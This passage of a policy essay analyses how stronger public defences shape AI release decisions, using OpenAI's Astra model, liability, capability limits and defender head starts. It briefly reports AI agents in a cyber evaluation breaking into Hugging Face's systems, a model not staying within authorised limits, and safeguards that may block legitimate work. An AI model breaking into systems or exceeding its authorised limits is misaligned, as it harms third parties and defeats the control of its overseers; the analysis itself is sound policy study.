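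OpenAI delayed parts of Astra's development and release while it strengthened its protections. It had also paused some training for two weeks after agents in one of its cyber evaluations broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. It did not restart one large training run until August 28. When it announced Astra's upcoming release, it limited advanced cyber work to a small group of testers at first and planned to widen access for defenders later through a program called Daybreak Blue. According to Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026), OpenAI warned that the safeguards might block legitimate tasks, including work unrelated to security.

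OpenAI based its case for release on its own safeguards. It did not cite rivals' models or the strength of outside defences as reasons for release, although it described helping defenders find and fix flaws as a central part of its approach.

| | Company's own safeguards | Rivals' models | Public defences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's policy since February 2026 | Count | Count, with extra approval if they play a major part | No specific clause, but could affect the risk assessment |
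| OpenAI's case for releasing Astra | Count | Not cited | Not cited as a reason for release |

Astra is therefore an example of safeguards making a company willing to release a more dangerous model. The safeguards were meant to do this, and it does not mean that the release increased total harm. In OpenAI's tests of attempts to get round its rules on hacking, Astra refused 91.5% of requests and its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, refused 59%. The share that got through fell from 41% to 8.5%, so the number of attempts multiplied by the harm from each success would have to grow about 4.8 times to cancel the reduction. A model that can attack well-protected systems might cause that much more damage per success. But OpenAI has additional safeguards that check requests and responses, and attackers may not behave like its testers, so this calculation can't show whether total harm rose or fell.

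Later in September, Reuters reported, citing the Wall Street Journal, that OpenAI had shelved the October release of a newer version, GPT-6.1 Astra. The model had not reliably stayed within its authorised limits in internal tests.

Developers are more cautious about releasing models than they were in 2024, so better public defences could now weaken that caution more, but they would remove only part of it. The pause after the Hugging Face attack and the decision on GPT-6.1 Astra concerned both criminals who might misuse models and models that might act without permission. More secure computer networks would limit the damage in both cases, but fraud warnings and DNA screening would give OpenAI little reason to release a model that it can't keep under control.

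The companies' own accounts are also weak evidence about motives. A developer could rely on public defences without mentioning them, or emphasise its own safeguards because they make it look responsible. A better test would use a case where public defences improve against one danger but not another. If governments strengthened DNA screening but not computer security, researchers could check whether developers relaxed their biological safeguards relative to their cyber safeguards. This difference-in-differences comparison would be imprecise because there are so few developers.

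### Liability and limits on release

Several policies could keep developers from offsetting the benefit of better defences with riskier releases. Full liability works in the earlier example because the developer weighs all the damage against its profit. In practice, a company can't pay more than it owns. If a disaster costs $100 billion and the developer is worth $40 billion, it faces at most 40% of the loss, which is within the range where defences backfire. Governments could require insurance for the rest, but this would encourage caution only if insurers charged more for riskier releases. Courts would also have to trace the harm to a particular model, which is difficult when a criminal has used several.

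A limit on capability avoids these problems, as the right-hand columns of the first table show, but if it binds only one company, its rivals are free to speed up. In Gan's model, one laboratory's restraint achieves much less than a common rule because its rivals slow down only partly. In Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues' model, by contrast, a credible commitment by one company leads the others to slow down as well. In both models, companies have a reason to want rules that bind all of them.

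Six leading AI and chip companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on September 29, 2026. It commits them to safety controls and audits, but it has no penalties and does not limit how fast they develop AI. Gan accepts that the audits could reduce risk by increasing safety effort, but expects no effect on the race, because each laboratory still gains as much by going faster.

Governments could also pay developers to show restraint. *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* (2023) suggests studying contracts that give developers cheaper computing power in return for committing to a level of safety. The commitment would be essential because, in the paper's model, cheaper computing power alone can make AI safer or more dangerous, depending on whether it improves safety or performance faster.

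### Release conditions tied to tested defences

A regulator could forbid the release of a more dangerous model until tests show that defences against that particular danger work. For example, inspectors might place disguised orders for hazardous DNA and count how many the suppliers catch.

If suppliers caught 80% of attempts, a model would have to make attempts five times as damaging in total to cancel the benefit. Permitting that large an increase would leave the public no safer. A regulator that wanted the public to keep half of the benefit could permit models up to three times as dangerous, which would leave 60% of the original harm (3 × 20%). But if suppliers actually caught only 60%, the same limit would raise harm by a fifth (3 × 40% is 120%). The rule should therefore use the low end of the test results, and inspectors should repeat the tests as models improve.

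The hardest part would be estimating whether a new model was three times as dangerous or ten times. The regulator should also set a minimum for the developer's own safeguards. Otherwise the developer might respond to good screening by doing less itself, as the general-purpose company does in the model by Laufer and colleagues.

### Giving defenders access first

A developer can let defenders use a model before the general public, as OpenAI planned to do with Astra's advanced cyber abilities. During testing, Astra found two previously unknown flaws in V8, the software that runs web-page code in the Chrome browser, and OpenAI began reporting them to V8's maintainers. If the maintainers fix the flaws before attackers get a similar model, the attackers gain nothing from finding them.

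The benefit of giving maintainers a head start with a new model depends on how fast they can fix the flaws it finds. Suppose a model can find 100 serious flaws and maintainers can fix 20 a week. After three weeks, 40 remain. If the three-week head start leads the developer to release a stronger model that can find 250 flaws, maintainers still fix only 60, leaving 190 that attackers could find. That is worse than releasing the weaker model to everyone at once, which would leave 100. A head start of a fixed number of weeks could therefore encourage the riskier releases whose harm it should prevent. A developer that instead waited until maintainers had fixed a set proportion of the flaws would have to wait longer to release a more dangerous model.

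OpenAI did not tie wider access to Astra's cyber tools to any such proportion. A strict rule would also be hard for one company to keep alone. If a rival released an equally capable model after the first week, attackers could use it to look for the 80 flaws that remained, and the first company would have lost customers by waiting.
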